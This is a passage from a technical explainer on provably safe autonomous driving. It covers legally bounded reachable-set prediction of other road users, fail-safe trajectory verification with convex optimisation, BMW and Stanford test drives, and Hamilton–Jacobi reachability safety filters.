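A rejection means that the exported data fail the test meant to guarantee the set, though the set itself may still be correct. The rejections led Qian and Platzer to faults in the software, which they used to construct other problems on which the tools returned sets that were definitely wrong. They did not test CORA. Confirming a correct result took between 16 seconds and half an hour, so for now a checker of this kind can test the software before a car goes on the road but is too slow to check each plan as the car drives.

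## The worst-case view: allow for all lawful behaviour and keep a fallback

An autonomous vehicle cannot avoid every collision, because another car can hit it from behind even while it waits at a red light. Researchers who plan for the worst case therefore aim for legal safety, meaning that the ego vehicle causes no collision as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. One program predicts everywhere that others could lawfully be over the next few seconds. A second makes sure that the ego vehicle always has a fallback path that avoids all those places.

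### Why the law sets the limit

Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, proposes that an ego vehicle allow for everything other traffic participants could do that is both physically possible and lawful. It then has to expect emergency braking, full acceleration and abrupt lane changes, but not a car doing 120 km/h in a town. The ego vehicle can't know what a pedestrian or another driver will do, because they may not have decided yet. Assuming the most likely behaviour makes for a comfortable ride but is unsafe when someone does something unlikely. If the ego vehicle allowed for everything physically possible, it could never safely pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road, because the other driver could swerve across at any moment.

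A planner could instead accept a small, known probability of collision. Koschi and Althoff estimate in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* that it would have to keep this probability at around 10⁻¹⁰ per five-second prediction to drive better than people do, and they consider such small probabilities difficult to verify. Koschi calculates that a test fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night at 75 km/h would need about 12 years to show that it causes 20% fewer deaths per kilometre than human drivers.

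Other definitions of safe driving do not require the impossible. Passive safety requires only that the ego vehicle be stationary when a collision happens. That suits a slow robot in a corridor, but a car could satisfy it by braking so abruptly that the lorry behind cannot stop in time. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety prescribes safe distances and the proper response when someone violates them. Koschi and his co-workers object that it assumes others will act according to common sense. Legal safety takes its assumptions from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. This has the advantage that courts already use traffic rules to decide who is responsible for an accident.

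Koschi and Althoff acknowledge that some people reject any restriction on what other road users might do. They reply that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than no guarantee, and that most probabilistic methods offer none. This is reasonable, but the value of the guarantee then depends on how often people follow the assumed rules.

### Several simple models

Nobody has an exact model of every car on the road. Koschi and Althoff use several simple models, each of which leaves out most of what limits a real vehicle. One includes only a limit on acceleration, for example, and another only the area that the vehicle may not enter because others have priority. A real, lawful manoeuvre satisfies all the models at once, so the intersection of their reachable sets still contains it:

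$$R_{\text{real}}(t) \subseteq R_1(t) \cap R_2(t) \cap \dots \cap R_m(t).$$

Leaving out a traffic rule can only make the intersection larger, because each added model can only shrink it. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on formalising the whole highway code. Using an intersection also lets the program compute each set separately, with a simple formula, and in parallel.

The models together include the following bounds. The last column will matter later, when somebody breaks one.

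| Bound | Default | What the program does after a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration in any direction | 8 m/s² for motor vehicles, 3.5 for cyclists, 1 for pedestrians | Raises the limit to just above the measured value |
| Speed in any direction | 70 m/s for motor vehicles, 12 for cyclists, 2 for pedestrians | Raises the limit to just above the measured value |
| Speed along the lane | 1.2 times the official limit | Raises the factor to just above the measured value |
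| Engine power | Less acceleration at speeds above 7 m/s | Drops the bound |
| Direction of travel | No reversing | Permits reversing |
| Steering | Wheel angle of at most 1 rad (57°), no U-turns within the lane | Drops the bound |
| Lanes | Only lanes that lead in the vehicle's own direction | Adds the oncoming lanes, then drops the bound |
| Road | No leaving the road | Drops the bound |
| Right of way | No entering areas where others have priority | Drops the bound |
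| Distance to the ego vehicle | A safe distance when following it or merging in front of it | Does not apply the bound to vehicles already ahead |

### The acceleration disc

The acceleration limit $a_{\max}$ alone confines a car to the growing disc described earlier. The disc's centre is where the car would be if it kept its starting velocity $v_0$ from its starting position $p_0$:

$$\text{centre } c(t) = p_0 + v_0t, \qquad \text{radius } r(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}t^2.$$

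For a car at 20 m/s with the default limit of 8 m/s², this gives:

| Time | Distance of the centre from the start | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 20 m | 4 m | 50 m² |
| 2 s | 40 m | 16 m | 804 m² |
| 3 s | 60 m | 36 m | 4,072 m² |

To cover the time between two of these moments, CommonRoad's SPOT tool draws a hexagon around both discs and everything in between, then enlarges it by half the car's length and width. A point has no heading, so the program also has to bound the car's heading. Koschi and Althoff prove that the heading can change by at most $\sin^{-1}(a_{\max}t/v_0)$, which is 24° after one second in this example. After 2.5 seconds the car could have stopped, and from then on the program allows for every heading.

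The disc alone would make ordinary driving impossible. Suppose the ego vehicle and an oncoming car, both 1.8 m wide, drive in the middle of neighbouring 3.5 m lanes. The gap between their sides will be 1.7 m when they pass. The disc's radius reaches 1.7 m after 0.65 seconds. In that time, two cars each travelling at 20 m/s get 26 m closer. The ego vehicle therefore could not verify that it would safely pass an oncoming car more than about 26 m away. Stopping at the side of its lane would not help, since the disc soon covers that spot too.

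### Road rules that leave room to drive

The lane rule solves this problem by cutting off the oncoming car's set at the centre line. By default, a vehicle may move into any neighbouring lane that leads in its own direction, but not into a lane for oncoming traffic. The Vienna Convention permits overtaking on the wrong side of the road only if it doesn't endanger or hinder oncoming traffic, so Koschi and Althoff treat it as unlawful near the ego vehicle. Users of the program can widen the lanes by a margin to allow for drivers who drift slightly over the markings.

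The same model limits how far a vehicle can get along its lane, allowing for drivers who cut corners. In a 90° bend, the inner edge of a 3.5 m lane is 2.7 m shorter than its centre line, so a car that follows that edge gets further around the bend at the same speed. The program measures progress along the shortest path, which follows the inside of each curve and jumps across the lane wherever the road starts to curve the other way. No real car can make that jump, but the result is an upper bound on how far one can get.

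Using the shortest path would put the rear end of the set in the wrong place, because a car braking on a longer path makes less progress than the model would predict. The lane model therefore places no limit on braking. The acceleration disc already contains every braking manoeuvre, and the intersection of the two sets is correctly bounded at both ends.

For the car at 20 m/s, the engine limit and the ban on reversing restrict the possible positions after three seconds to between 25 and 71 m ahead of its starting point. If the road has only one lane in that direction, these positions cover about 160 m², or 4% of the disc. A speed limit of 70 km/h, multiplied by the factor of 1.2, would cap the car's speed at 84 km/h and reduce the farthest position from 71 to 68 m.

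The steering bound excludes a circle on each side that the vehicle cannot enter because its wheels do not turn sharply enough. This helps mostly with slow vehicles whose heading the sensors measure accurately. The bound achieves very little with the default values, which combine a short wheelbase with a large steering angle to be valid for almost any car. For a car 1.8 m wide, they give a circle with a radius of only 26 cm. Koschi and Althoff advise users to adapt these values to the vehicle regulations of the relevant country.

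At a junction where the ego vehicle has priority, the prediction for an oncoming car can exclude a left turn across the ego vehicle's path. The ego vehicle has to determine priority from its own map and traffic-light recognition. Without this information, the program includes the turn in its prediction, which is safe but can leave the ego vehicle with no verified way forward.

Finally, the other driver has duties towards the ego vehicle. Someone who merges in front of it must leave enough room for it to stop if they then brake hard. In the simplest case this safe distance is

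$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_{\text{ego}}^2}{2a_{\text{ego}}} - \frac{v^2}{2a} + v_{\text{ego}}T,$$

where $T$ is the ego vehicle's reaction time, $v$ is the other vehicle's speed, and $a_{\text{ego}}$ and $a$ are the hardest braking of the two vehicles. If both drive at 20 m/s and brake equally well, the braking distances cancel out and a reaction time of one second gives 20 m. If the merging car drives at 25 m/s, the distance shrinks to 6 m. The program subtracts the protected area from the other car's set, so here it has to err on the small side, and it uses the highest speed that the other car could have reached. The protected area runs from the rear of the ego vehicle's starting position to the far end of the safe distance in front. A car that stays behind may therefore come up to that starting position but no further, because its driver is responsible for keeping a distance.

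Other cars also limit one another. If a fast car follows a slow one on a two-lane road, the fast car's set, computed on its own, may extend past the slow car, even though the fast car cannot drive through it. Koschi and Althoff's interaction-aware version trims the following car's set at the furthest point the leading car could reach. In their example, an overtaking ego vehicle must be back in its lane before two oncoming cars arrive, and its plan passes the test only after the trimming. The program stops trimming where the road forks and the order of the two cars becomes uncertain. It also does not trim sets on roads with several lanes in one direction, where the following car can overtake.

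Pedestrians need fewer models. A standing pedestrian who accelerates at 1 m/s² reaches the speed limit of 2 m/s after two seconds. The disc of positions they could reach has a radius of 2 m by then and 4 m a second later. The defaults correspond to a brisk walk, so they exclude anyone who starts running.

### Road users who may be hidden

All of this assumes that the ego vehicle has detected the other road user. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) extends the method to undetected road users. It places a single virtual vehicle at each critical edge of the field of view and uses intervals for its state, so the vehicle may be anywhere along the edge, at any speed up to slightly above the limit and with any heading within a given range. The reachable set computed from these intervals contains that of every real vehicle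 that might emerge there, provided the real vehicle keeps to the limits. The paper rejects the alternative of placing many virtual cars at random in the hidden area, because no number of random cars proves anything about the ones left out.

Many edges are harmless. Orzechowski and colleagues skip edges on lanes that never meet the ego vehicle's route, on lanes without right of way, and where traffic drives out of view. If several edges cross the same lane, only the foremost one matters.

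Koschi and Althoff extended this to pedestrians, cyclists and stationary obstacles. The type of phantom depends on where it is:

- On the road ahead, the program places a stationary phantom at the edge of the field of view. A hidden car that stands still leaves the ego vehicle less room than one that drives on.
- On a crossing lane, it places a moving vehicle or cyclist whose speed may be anything from zero to the maximum.
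- Where people walk, it places a pedestrian who may set off in any direction.

In a simulation of a city intersection, the sensor range was 33 m, and two vehicles and a cyclist blocked parts of the view. The program created three moving phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantoms. The speed limit was 50 km/h, but the program had to allow for a hidden car about to appear at 60 km/h.

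Assuming stationary phantoms amounts to the old rule that drivers should be able to stop within the distance they can see. If the ego vehicle reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², it can drive at about 54 km/h with a view of 33 m, so the rule would not slow it down at this intersection, though it would in thick fog.

### When someone breaks a rule

In every planning cycle, the program compares each road user's measured state with the bounds. If it finds a violation, it relaxes the bound for that road user only. Suppose a car drives at 90 km/h where the limit is 70. This is more than the permitted 1.2 times the limit, so the program replaces the factor of 1.2 with the measured ratio of 1.29 plus 0.1. The extra 0.1 prevents the car from breaking the new bound in the next cycle. The car's predicted top speed rises to 97 km/h, its set becomes longer, and the ego vehicle has less road to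 plan with. For reversing, the program only counts speeds above 1 m/s as a violation, because a noisy measurement can make a stationary car appear to roll backwards.

The lane, steering, priority and safe-distance models all assume that the vehicle stays on the road. If a car leaves the mapped road, for instance to enter an unmapped car park, the program must drop all four and use only the disc, which has a radius of 36 m after three seconds. In the Munich test drives, the program relaxed bounds far more often for pedestrians and cyclists than for motor vehicles.

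*Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm*, a press notice on later work with this prediction, is a little too strict in claiming that the method works only if human drivers drive legally. The ego vehicle can still protect itself from a speeding car once it has measured the speed. But the assumption of lawful behaviour is relaxed only after a driver has violated it, so the predicted set does not cover a sudden crossing of the centre line before the driver does so. By then, the ego vehicle may be unable to escape. Once a collision is inevitable, Koschi and Althoff recommend switching to a mode that reduces the severity of the impact.

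Users can also relax a bound in advance. For example, the program could assume that any child near a school might run into the road. The boundary of "lawful" behaviour is therefore partly a design choice, and a wider boundary makes the vehicle more cautious.

### The last moment to react

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff use these sets to check the trajectories proposed by an ordinary planner. The planner's intended trajectory usually extends several seconds ahead and avoids only the most likely motion of other road users. A safety layer works out how long the intended trajectory stays safe and attaches a fail-safe trajectory to the end of that safe part. The car may drive only this combined trajectory.

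This arrangement works even though the reachable sets grow rapidly. A full intended trajectory will often enter some area that another car could reach, but the safety layer doesn't have to reject it for that reason, because the ego vehicle will replan long before it gets there. The safety layer needs to verify only the next stretch and a fallback that starts at the end of it.

The way out has to lead somewhere safe, and a trajectory that is merely free of collisions until the end of its horizon is not enough. It might end at 100 km/h one metre behind another car. Pek and Althoff therefore define the invariably safe set $S(t)$, which contains every state at time $t$ from which the ego vehicle can remain free of collisions forever. The time-to-react is the last moment at which the intended trajectory $x(t)$ is still inside this set:

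$$t_{\text{TTR}} = \sup\{\, t \in [t_0, t_h] : x(t) \in S(t) \,\},$$

where $t_0$ is the start of the trajectory and $t_h$ its end. The fail-safe trajectory begins at that moment, since a safety system should interfere as late as possible.

When the ego vehicle follows another car at 20 m/s with a 20 m gap, its time-to-react is one second if we ignore its own reaction delay. It can start braking up to one second after the car ahead does and still avoid a collision. If the car ahead is still driving at 20 m/s with the same gap at the next planning cycle, the time-to-react is again one second.

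Computing $S(t)$ exactly would mean examining every possible future. Pek and Althoff compute a part of it from two conditions, either of which is sufficient. The ego vehicle is safe if it is far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop, which is the same safe-distance rule as before. It is also safe if it has enough room to swerve into a free neighbouring lane. To move sideways by a distance $d$ with a lateral acceleration of up to $a_{\text{lat}}$ takes

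$$t_{\text{eva}} = \sqrt{2d/a_{\text{lat}}} + \delta_{\text{steer}},$$

where $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ is the delay of the steering. The gap must be at least as long as the distance that the ego vehicle covers in this time, minus the distance that the braking vehicle ahead covers.

With the values that Pek and Althoff set for their test car, a swerve of one lane width (3.5 m) at up to 8 m/s² takes 1.24 s, including a delay of 0.3 s. Suppose both vehicles drive at 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) and the one ahead may brake at 5 m/s². The ego vehicle then needs a gap of 3.8 m to swerve, or 7.7 m to stop at its own limit of 4 m/s². It can therefore start a swerve later than it can start braking, but swerving requires an empty lane in which the car can then brake safely.

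### Finding the fallback by convex optimisation

The safety layer has to find a fail-safe trajectory within a fraction of a second, or quickly establish that none exists. Most trajectory problems are unsuitable for this because they have many local optima, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and a solver can get stuck in the wrong one. In a convex problem, any solution that cannot be improved locally is the best one overall, and fast solvers exist for such problems.

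Pek and Althoff obtain convex problems by planning the motion along the road before the motion across it. Along the road, they choose the position $s(t)$ to keep acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) small:

$$\text{minimise } \; w_a\ddot{s}^2 + w_j\dddot{s}^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{\min}(t) \le s(t) \le s_{\max}(t),$$

together with limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. The weights $w_a$ and $w_j$ set the balance between the two terms, which are added up over all time steps. The bounds $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ come directly from the predicted occupancies. For a car that stays in its lane the program leaves out $s_{\min}$, because following drivers have to keep their distance. Further terms in the cost favour steady braking over a short, violent peak.

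The motion across the road follows from the heading $\theta$ and the curvature $\kappa$ of the path. If the car points roughly along the road, whose direction is $\theta_\Gamma$, its sideways position $d$ obeys

$$\dot{d} = v(t)(\theta - \theta_\Gamma), \qquad \dot{\theta} = v(t)\kappa.$$

The product of speed and heading would normally make the equations nonlinear, but here they are linear because the planning along the road has already fixed $v(t)$. Three circles represent the car's body, and each must stay between a left and a right limit at every time step.

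Braking and steering share the limited total force that tyres can provide. The program first tries to avoid the danger by braking alone, which passengers tend to prefer. If that isn't enough, it calculates how much sideways acceleration a swerve requires and limits braking to what the tyres can still provide. For example, if the total limit is 8 m/s² and the swerve takes 4.8 m/s², $\sqrt{8^2 - 4.8^2} = 6.4$ m/s² remains for braking.

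The solver for the convex problem accepts only linear constraints, but the safe distance required in the end state grows with the square of the speed. Pek and Althoff therefore replace this curve with a chain of straight lines that never lie below it. For braking at 4 m/s², a single line between 5 and 10 m/s adds up to 0.8 m to the required distance. More lines reduce the excess but slow the solver down.

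Planning the two directions separately can fail where planning braking and steering together would have worked. The solver can also fail for numerical reasons. Neither failure affects the guarantee, because the car already has a fallback.

### Why the old fallback stays valid

Pek and Althoff prove this by induction. At the start the car is parked, and its fallback is to stay parked. Suppose that in some later cycle it is driving a verified trajectory, consisting of a safe stretch and a fail-safe trajectory. If the safety layer can verify the planner's next proposal, the car switches to it and again has a fallback. If not, the car continues on the old trajectory, whose fail-safe part still ends in a safe state. So a safe plan in one cycle guarantees a safe plan in every later cycle, a property known as recursive feasibility.

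The old fallback remains safe even though the situation has changed, because the old prediction covered everything other road users could lawfully do from then until the end of the fallback. That includes what they have done since and anything lawful they do next. New measurements can rule out some of these possibilities but cannot add new lawful ones.

This induction also requires phantom road users. When the safety layer checks the fallback, it has not yet detected a person who later steps out from behind a parked van. Without a phantom at the edge of the van, the check would not cover that person's path, and the induction would fail.

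The proof applies to the planned path, but a real car deviates from it. Pek and Althoff don't account for this deviation, but they note that a planner could do so by enlarging the obstacles by a fixed margin or by computing the car's own reachable set, as Althoff and Dolan did with their Cadillac. Their proof by induction also holds only if the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view.

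The safety layer works with any planner, including a machine-learning planner that nobody can fully analyse, so a manufacturer could replace the planner without proving the new one safe. Regulators would only have to certify the safety layer, though Pek and Althoff point out that authorities must first write the certification rules.

### Test drives with foam and simulated obstacles

Pek and Althoff tested the safety layer in 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 series, and the car avoided collisions in all of them. They describe three in detail.

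In one test, the researchers wrote a malicious planner that aimed for random speeds and swung the car from side to side with random frequency and amplitude, within the car's physical limits. They placed a foam dummy of a car at a random spot in the lane. The planner accelerated the car to about 10 m/s without reacting to the dummy. After seven seconds, at the last moment to react, the fail-safe trajectory took over and the car stopped directly in front of the dummy.

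In the next experiment, the other car was simulated in the ego vehicle's software. It cut in from the left and made an emergency stop while the ego vehicle, initially about 45 m behind it, was driving at 12.6 m/s. The ego vehicle swerved onto the hard shoulder with a lateral acceleration of 4.1 m/s². The swerve could begin one time step (0.25 s) later than braking could have, as the gap calculation would suggest.

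The third experiment combined both kinds of obstacle. A foam pedestrian dummy stood near the right-hand edge of the lane, where the car's sensors could detect it, and the software simulated its step into the road at 1.5 m/s. Pek and Althoff timed the step for the last moment to react, so that the car had to swerve. The car moved into the left lane at 12.2 m/s, passed the dummy and braked to a stop. Its lateral acceleration reached 4.8 m/s², the highest in any of the experiments.

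These drives show that a real car can follow the fail-safe trajectories, even though the planner uses a simplified model. They are much weaker evidence for the prediction, because no person controlled any of the three obstacles. The prediction also assumed tighter limits on acceleration and braking than the defaults that Koschi and Althoff suggest, with 5 m/s² instead of 8 for other vehicles and 0.6 m/s² instead of 1 for pedestrians. The lower limit for vehicles reduces the radius of the disc after three seconds from 36 to 22.5 m. The guarantee would not cover a driver who brakes harder than 5 m/s², which many cars can do on a dry road.

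In a slower test by Koschi and Althoff in November 2018, a pedestrian did walk in front of the car. A self-driving BMW 5 series drove through a car park at 2 m/s (7 km/h), following trajectories planned without considering pedestrians. The safety layer added a braking manoeuvre to each trajectory and checked the result against the pedestrian's set. When the pedestrian blocked the path, the check failed, so the car carried out the last verified manoeuvre and stopped. A few seconds later the pedestrian walked away, a new trajectory passed the check, and the car moved on. The goal was only passive safety, which is adequate at walking pace in a car park.

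Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, also ran user studies with an adaptive cruise control system and found that the safety layer made people feel significantly safer and more comfortable.

### Recorded city traffic

Denser traffic was too complex for the test drives, so for *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Koschi and their colleagues recorded real city traffic with a BMW 7 series and then simulated an ego vehicle driving through the recordings. A new cycle began every 0.6 seconds, and each fallback started as soon as the next cycle was due, which was a simpler schedule than starting it at the last moment to react. To find a way through tight spaces, the planner first used reachability analysis to identify corridors that the ego vehicle could physically drive through,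 and then used convex optimisation to search within them.

One recording shows a left turn at an intersection, with oncoming cars and a cyclist in a separate lane. The ego vehicle had to give way to all of them and was not allowed to stop inside the intersection. For about three seconds, the safety layer could not rule out a collision with an oncoming car before the cyclist had definitely passed, so the fail-safe trajectory held the ego vehicle at the entrance. As soon as the cyclist had passed, a new trajectory met the safety check, and the ego vehicle completed its turn ahead of the oncoming traffic. The wait resulted from the reachable sets, without anyone having programmed the vehicle to wait for the cyclist.

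In another recording, a man looking at his phone walked along the pavement and then crossed the road in front of the traffic. In the first cycle, the ego vehicle obtained a fallback that would keep it behind him. The next three intended trajectories failed the check because they would have led to a collision with him, so the ego vehicle carried out the fallback and slowed down. It accelerated again after he had crossed.

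This success depended on the researchers' earlier decision to relax the bounds for this pedestrian because he was visibly inattentive. The standard prediction could have left out his crossing, since crossing the road in front of traffic is unlawful, and the ego vehicle might then have had no suitable fallback when he stepped off the pavement. An autonomous vehicle would have to either recognise inattention by itself or make the same allowance for every pedestrian.

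The researchers ran both recordings with three different planners. Two avoided the most likely motion of other road users, one by continuous optimisation and the other by choosing from a grid of sampled states. The third ignored other road users, to imitate a learning system that has not yet learned to avoid collisions. The ego vehicle drove only verified trajectories with all three planners. With the planner that ignored traffic, it approached the intersection too fast and had to brake at up to 6 m/s², but then stood still for less than two seconds. In the recording with the pedestrian, the safety layer had to correct this planner repeatedly, but its average speed was still slightly higher than that of the planner that used continuous optimisation (6.4 m/s compared with 6.1 m/s).

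The recorded road users had reacted to the BMW, which a person was driving, and could not respond to the simulated ego vehicle. The recordings therefore do not show how people would behave around a car that brakes from 8 m/s for reasons they cannot see. The safety layer still found lawful, collision-free trajectories in real and fairly crowded scenes, even when the planner it supervised was very poor at avoiding other road users.

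## The game view: work out in advance when a collision can still be avoided

Pek and Althoff's fail-safe trajectory is a single path that has to avoid every place where others could lawfully be. Suppose another car drives level with the ego vehicle at 20 m/s and might change lanes at any moment. In three seconds it could be anywhere from 25 to 71 m further along the road. No path along the neighbouring lane reliably avoids that whole stretch, since even full braking only takes the ego vehicle to the rear end of it. Yet the other car can't brake and accelerate at the same time. An ego vehicle that waits to see what the car does could drop back if it speeds up, or pull ahead if it slows down. (Koschi and Althoff escape this particular problem by assuming that a merging driver leaves a safe distance.)

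In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) argue that planning around forward reachable sets ignores the ego vehicle's ability to see what the other driver does and respond. Short horizons and frequent replanning make the plan less cautious, but they consider this insufficient for close encounters, in which a car may have to edge towards another to show that it wants to merge. They treat the encounter as a two-player game and solve it before the drive. This produces a table that shows, for each combination of positions and speeds, whether the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision no matter what the other driver does.

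### The value of the game

Whether two cars collide depends on where they are relative to each other, so the state $x$ describes the other car as seen from the ego vehicle. Leung and colleagues use seven variables: how far the other car is ahead and to the side, its relative heading, its speed, and the ego vehicle's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The state changes according to

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u, d),$$

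where $u$ is the ego vehicle's steering and its driving or braking force, and $d$ is the other driver's turning rate and acceleration. The letter $d$ stands for disturbance. The mathematics treats the other driver like a wind that always blows in the worst direction.

Let $l(x)$ be the distance between the outlines of the two cars, with a negative sign if they overlap. The game starts at a time $t < 0$ and ends at time 0. Its value is

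$$V(x,t) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{d(\cdot)}\; \min_{s \in [t,0]} l(x(s)),$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, a rule that chooses the ego vehicle's controls from the current state. The value is therefore the smallest distance between the cars during the game if the ego vehicle does its best to keep them apart and the other driver does everything possible to cause a crash. If $V$ is positive, some policy prevents a collision for the whole game, whatever the other driver does. If $V$ is zero or negative, the other driver can force the cars to touch. The states with $V \le 0$ form the backward reachable set, which the ego vehicle has to stay out of.

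Nobody can try out every policy. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead finds the value by working backwards from the end of the game. Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, write the equation as

$$\min\Big\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H(x, \nabla V),\;\; l(x) - V(x,t) \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,0) = l(x),$$

$$H(x, \nabla V) = \min_{d \in D}\, \max_{u \in U}\; \nabla V(x,t)^\top f(x,u,d).$$

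- The condition $V(x,0) = l(x)$ covers a game of zero length, in which the smallest distance is the present one.
- The gradient $\nabla V$ gives the change in value for a small change in each state variable. Multiplied by $f$, it gives the rate at which the value changes as the cars move. $H$ is that rate when both players choose their best controls from the allowed sets $U$ and $D$.
- Where $\partial V/\partial t + H = 0$, starting the game a moment earlier changes the value by exactly as much as the players can achieve in that moment.
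- The term $l(x) - V(x,t)$ prevents the value from exceeding the present distance. Without it, two cars that had already collided and were now separating could count as safe.

Leung and colleagues write the minimum and maximum in $H$ in the opposite order. This doesn't change the value of $H$, because the two drivers' controls appear in separate terms of $f$, so neither driver's best choice depends on the other's.

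A program solves the equation on a grid of states, starting from $l$ and stepping backwards in time. If the other car is neither faster nor more manoeuvrable than the ego vehicle, the values eventually stop changing, and the result holds for a game of any length. Otherwise, the guarantee may cover only the horizon the program computed.

### Braking behind another car

Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car at a gap $g$ and is closing in on it at speed $w$. The ego vehicle can brake at up to 8 m/s² and the car ahead at up to 5 m/s². If $u$ and $d$ are the two decelerations, then $\dot{g} = -w$ and $\dot{w} = d - u$. The worst that the driver ahead can do is brake fully, which leaves the ego vehicle 3 m/s² with which to reduce the closing speed. As long as both cars keep moving, the value is

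$$V(g,w) = g - \frac{w^2}{2 \cdot 3} \;\text{ if } w > 0, \qquad V(g,w) = g \;\text{ if } w \le 0.$$

If the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and the car ahead at 14 m/s, the closing speed is 6 m/s and the ego vehicle needs a gap of 6 m. With a gap of 10 m, the value is 4 m, so the cars are still 4 m apart after both drivers brake fully for two seconds. With a gap of 5 m, the value is −1 m, and the driver ahead can cause a collision.

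This formula satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. For $w > 0$ the gradient is $(1, -w/3)$, so the value changes at the rate $-w - \tfrac{w}{3}(d-u)$. This rate is zero when $u = 8$ and $d = 5$. The value can fall if the ego vehicle brakes less than fully, and it rises if the driver ahead brakes less.

At equal speeds the value is the gap, so even half a metre counts as safe, but this is true only if the ego vehicle reacts instantly. With a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds it needs a gap of 0.6 m, and with a delay of one second it needs 6.7 m. If the model leaves out this delay, the computed value is too high.

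The example also shows why the cars' relative braking strength matters. If the car ahead could brake at 8 m/s² too, the ego vehicle could not reduce the closing speed until the car ahead came to a stop. The required gap would then be 12.75 m, and computing it requires both speeds, not just their difference.

### A filter between the planner and the wheels

On the road, a program looks up the value many times a second. The planner controls the car as long as the value stays above a small threshold. When the value drops to the threshold, a safety filter intervenes. The simplest filter applies whichever control raises the value fastest, often full braking or full steering, and overrides the planner until the danger has passed.

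Leung and colleagues wanted a gentler intervention. Their filter permits every control that keeps the value from falling, even if the other driver does the worst:

$$\Big\{\, u \;:\; \min_{d}\; \nabla V(x)^\top f(x,u,d) \ge 0 \,\Big\}.$$

The car's tracking controller then chooses the permitted control that follows the planned trajectory most closely. In the braking example, only full braking is permitted while the gap is closing, but Leung and colleagues argue that there is often more choice. The controller runs 100 times a second, whereas their planner updates its trajectory about three times a second. Two compromises weaken the safety guarantee. The controller replaces the set of permitted controls with a linear approximation so that it can run that fast, and it may violate the safety condition at a high penalty, because otherwise the solver might find no solution.

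The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes such filters as reactive. It contrasts them with planners that prepare in advance a separate branch for each thing the other driver might do. A filter that acts only at the boundary leaves the planner free for longer, but its interventions can be abrupt.

### A full-size car and a careless driver

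Leung and colleagues tested their filter on X1, a full-size experimental car at Stanford. X1 and a simulated car started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited distance, as cars do when one joins a motorway and the other leaves it. The researchers reduced the mean speed from about 28 to 8 m/s for the tests. A person steered the simulated car with a joystick and deliberately swerved towards X1, which had perfect information about the simulated car's position.

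With the tracking controller alone, X1 did not react to the intrusion. A filter that switched to the strongest avoidance manoeuvre sent X1 far outside its lane. The gentler filter braked and swerved less, yet it scored almost as well on safety as the switching filter and almost as well on smoothness as the tracking controller alone. In a simulation, the researchers also tested a controller designed on the assumption that the other car would keep its speed and heading. When that car curved into the lane, this controller caused a collision that the filter avoided.

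In another test, the other car was real but only a tenth of full size, with a mast so that X1's laser sensors could detect it. X1 avoided it at about 4 m/s despite imperfect measurements.

In theory, a value that starts out positive never becomes negative. In the experiments and simulations, it dropped below zero every time, so the guarantee failed. In one run it fell from about 0.5 m to −0.3 m within a few tenths of a second. A value of −0.3 m means that a driver intent on a crash could have made the cars overlap by 30 cm, not that they actually touched. Leung and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the model, which lets the ego vehicle's steering jump to any angle at once, whereas X1 needs about two seconds to turn its wheels from one extreme to the other.

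Intervening earlier would not solve this. With a threshold above 0.5 m, the ego vehicle could not swap lanes even with a cooperative driver. The threshold used was 5 cm, and even then the other car could make the ego vehicle swerve by driving slightly off-centre in its own lane. In the model, the other car can change the curvature of its path instantly, which no real car can do. So the computed set was too optimistic about the ego vehicle and too pessimistic about the other driver.

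In some of the faster trials, the filter also steered X1 completely out of its lanes. Leung and colleagues therefore added a virtual wall at the roadside and, in simulation, compared two ways of avoiding it. With a second table of values for the wall, the car braked almost to a standstill and then steered as far as it could. When the tracking controller treated the wall as a limit on the car's path over the next few seconds, the car returned smoothly to the road. They conclude that the game is useful only for obstacles whose movement is uncertain.

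### Narrowing the other driver's options

The game accounts for the ego vehicle's reactions but does not assume that the other driver wants to avoid a collision. Li and colleagues point out that in crowded traffic, the resulting sets can be so large that the ego vehicle can hardly operate. They use a prediction to shrink $D$, the set of controls the other driver may choose from.

In the braking example, suppose the car ahead is predicted to brake at no more than 2 m/s². The ego vehicle can then brake at least 6 m/s² harder than the car ahead, instead of 3 m/s², and at a closing speed of 6 m/s it needs a gap of only 3 m. If the car ahead actually brakes at 5 m/s², the true value at that gap is −3 m.

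Li and colleagues collected predicted trajectories of cars at a T-junction and a roundabout and extracted 4,276 pairs of acceleration and turning rate. They sorted the pairs into six driving modes: slowing down, steady driving, speeding up, turning left, turning right and driving round a roundabout. Each mode has its own limits on acceleration and turning rate, and its own table of values. A seventh table, for behaviour that fits none of the modes, assumes the full physical limits. During the drive, the program classifies the latest prediction and switches to the matching table.

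The researchers simulated three pairs of routes at each location, with the ego vehicle aiming for 2 m/s. Over all six cases, the cars came within half a metre of each other 32 times without a safety filter, twice with the prediction-based filter and once with the ordinary worst-case filter. The prediction kept the ego vehicle closer to its planned path in five of the six cases. In one roundabout case, it reduced the average deviation from 4.7 to 3.0 m.

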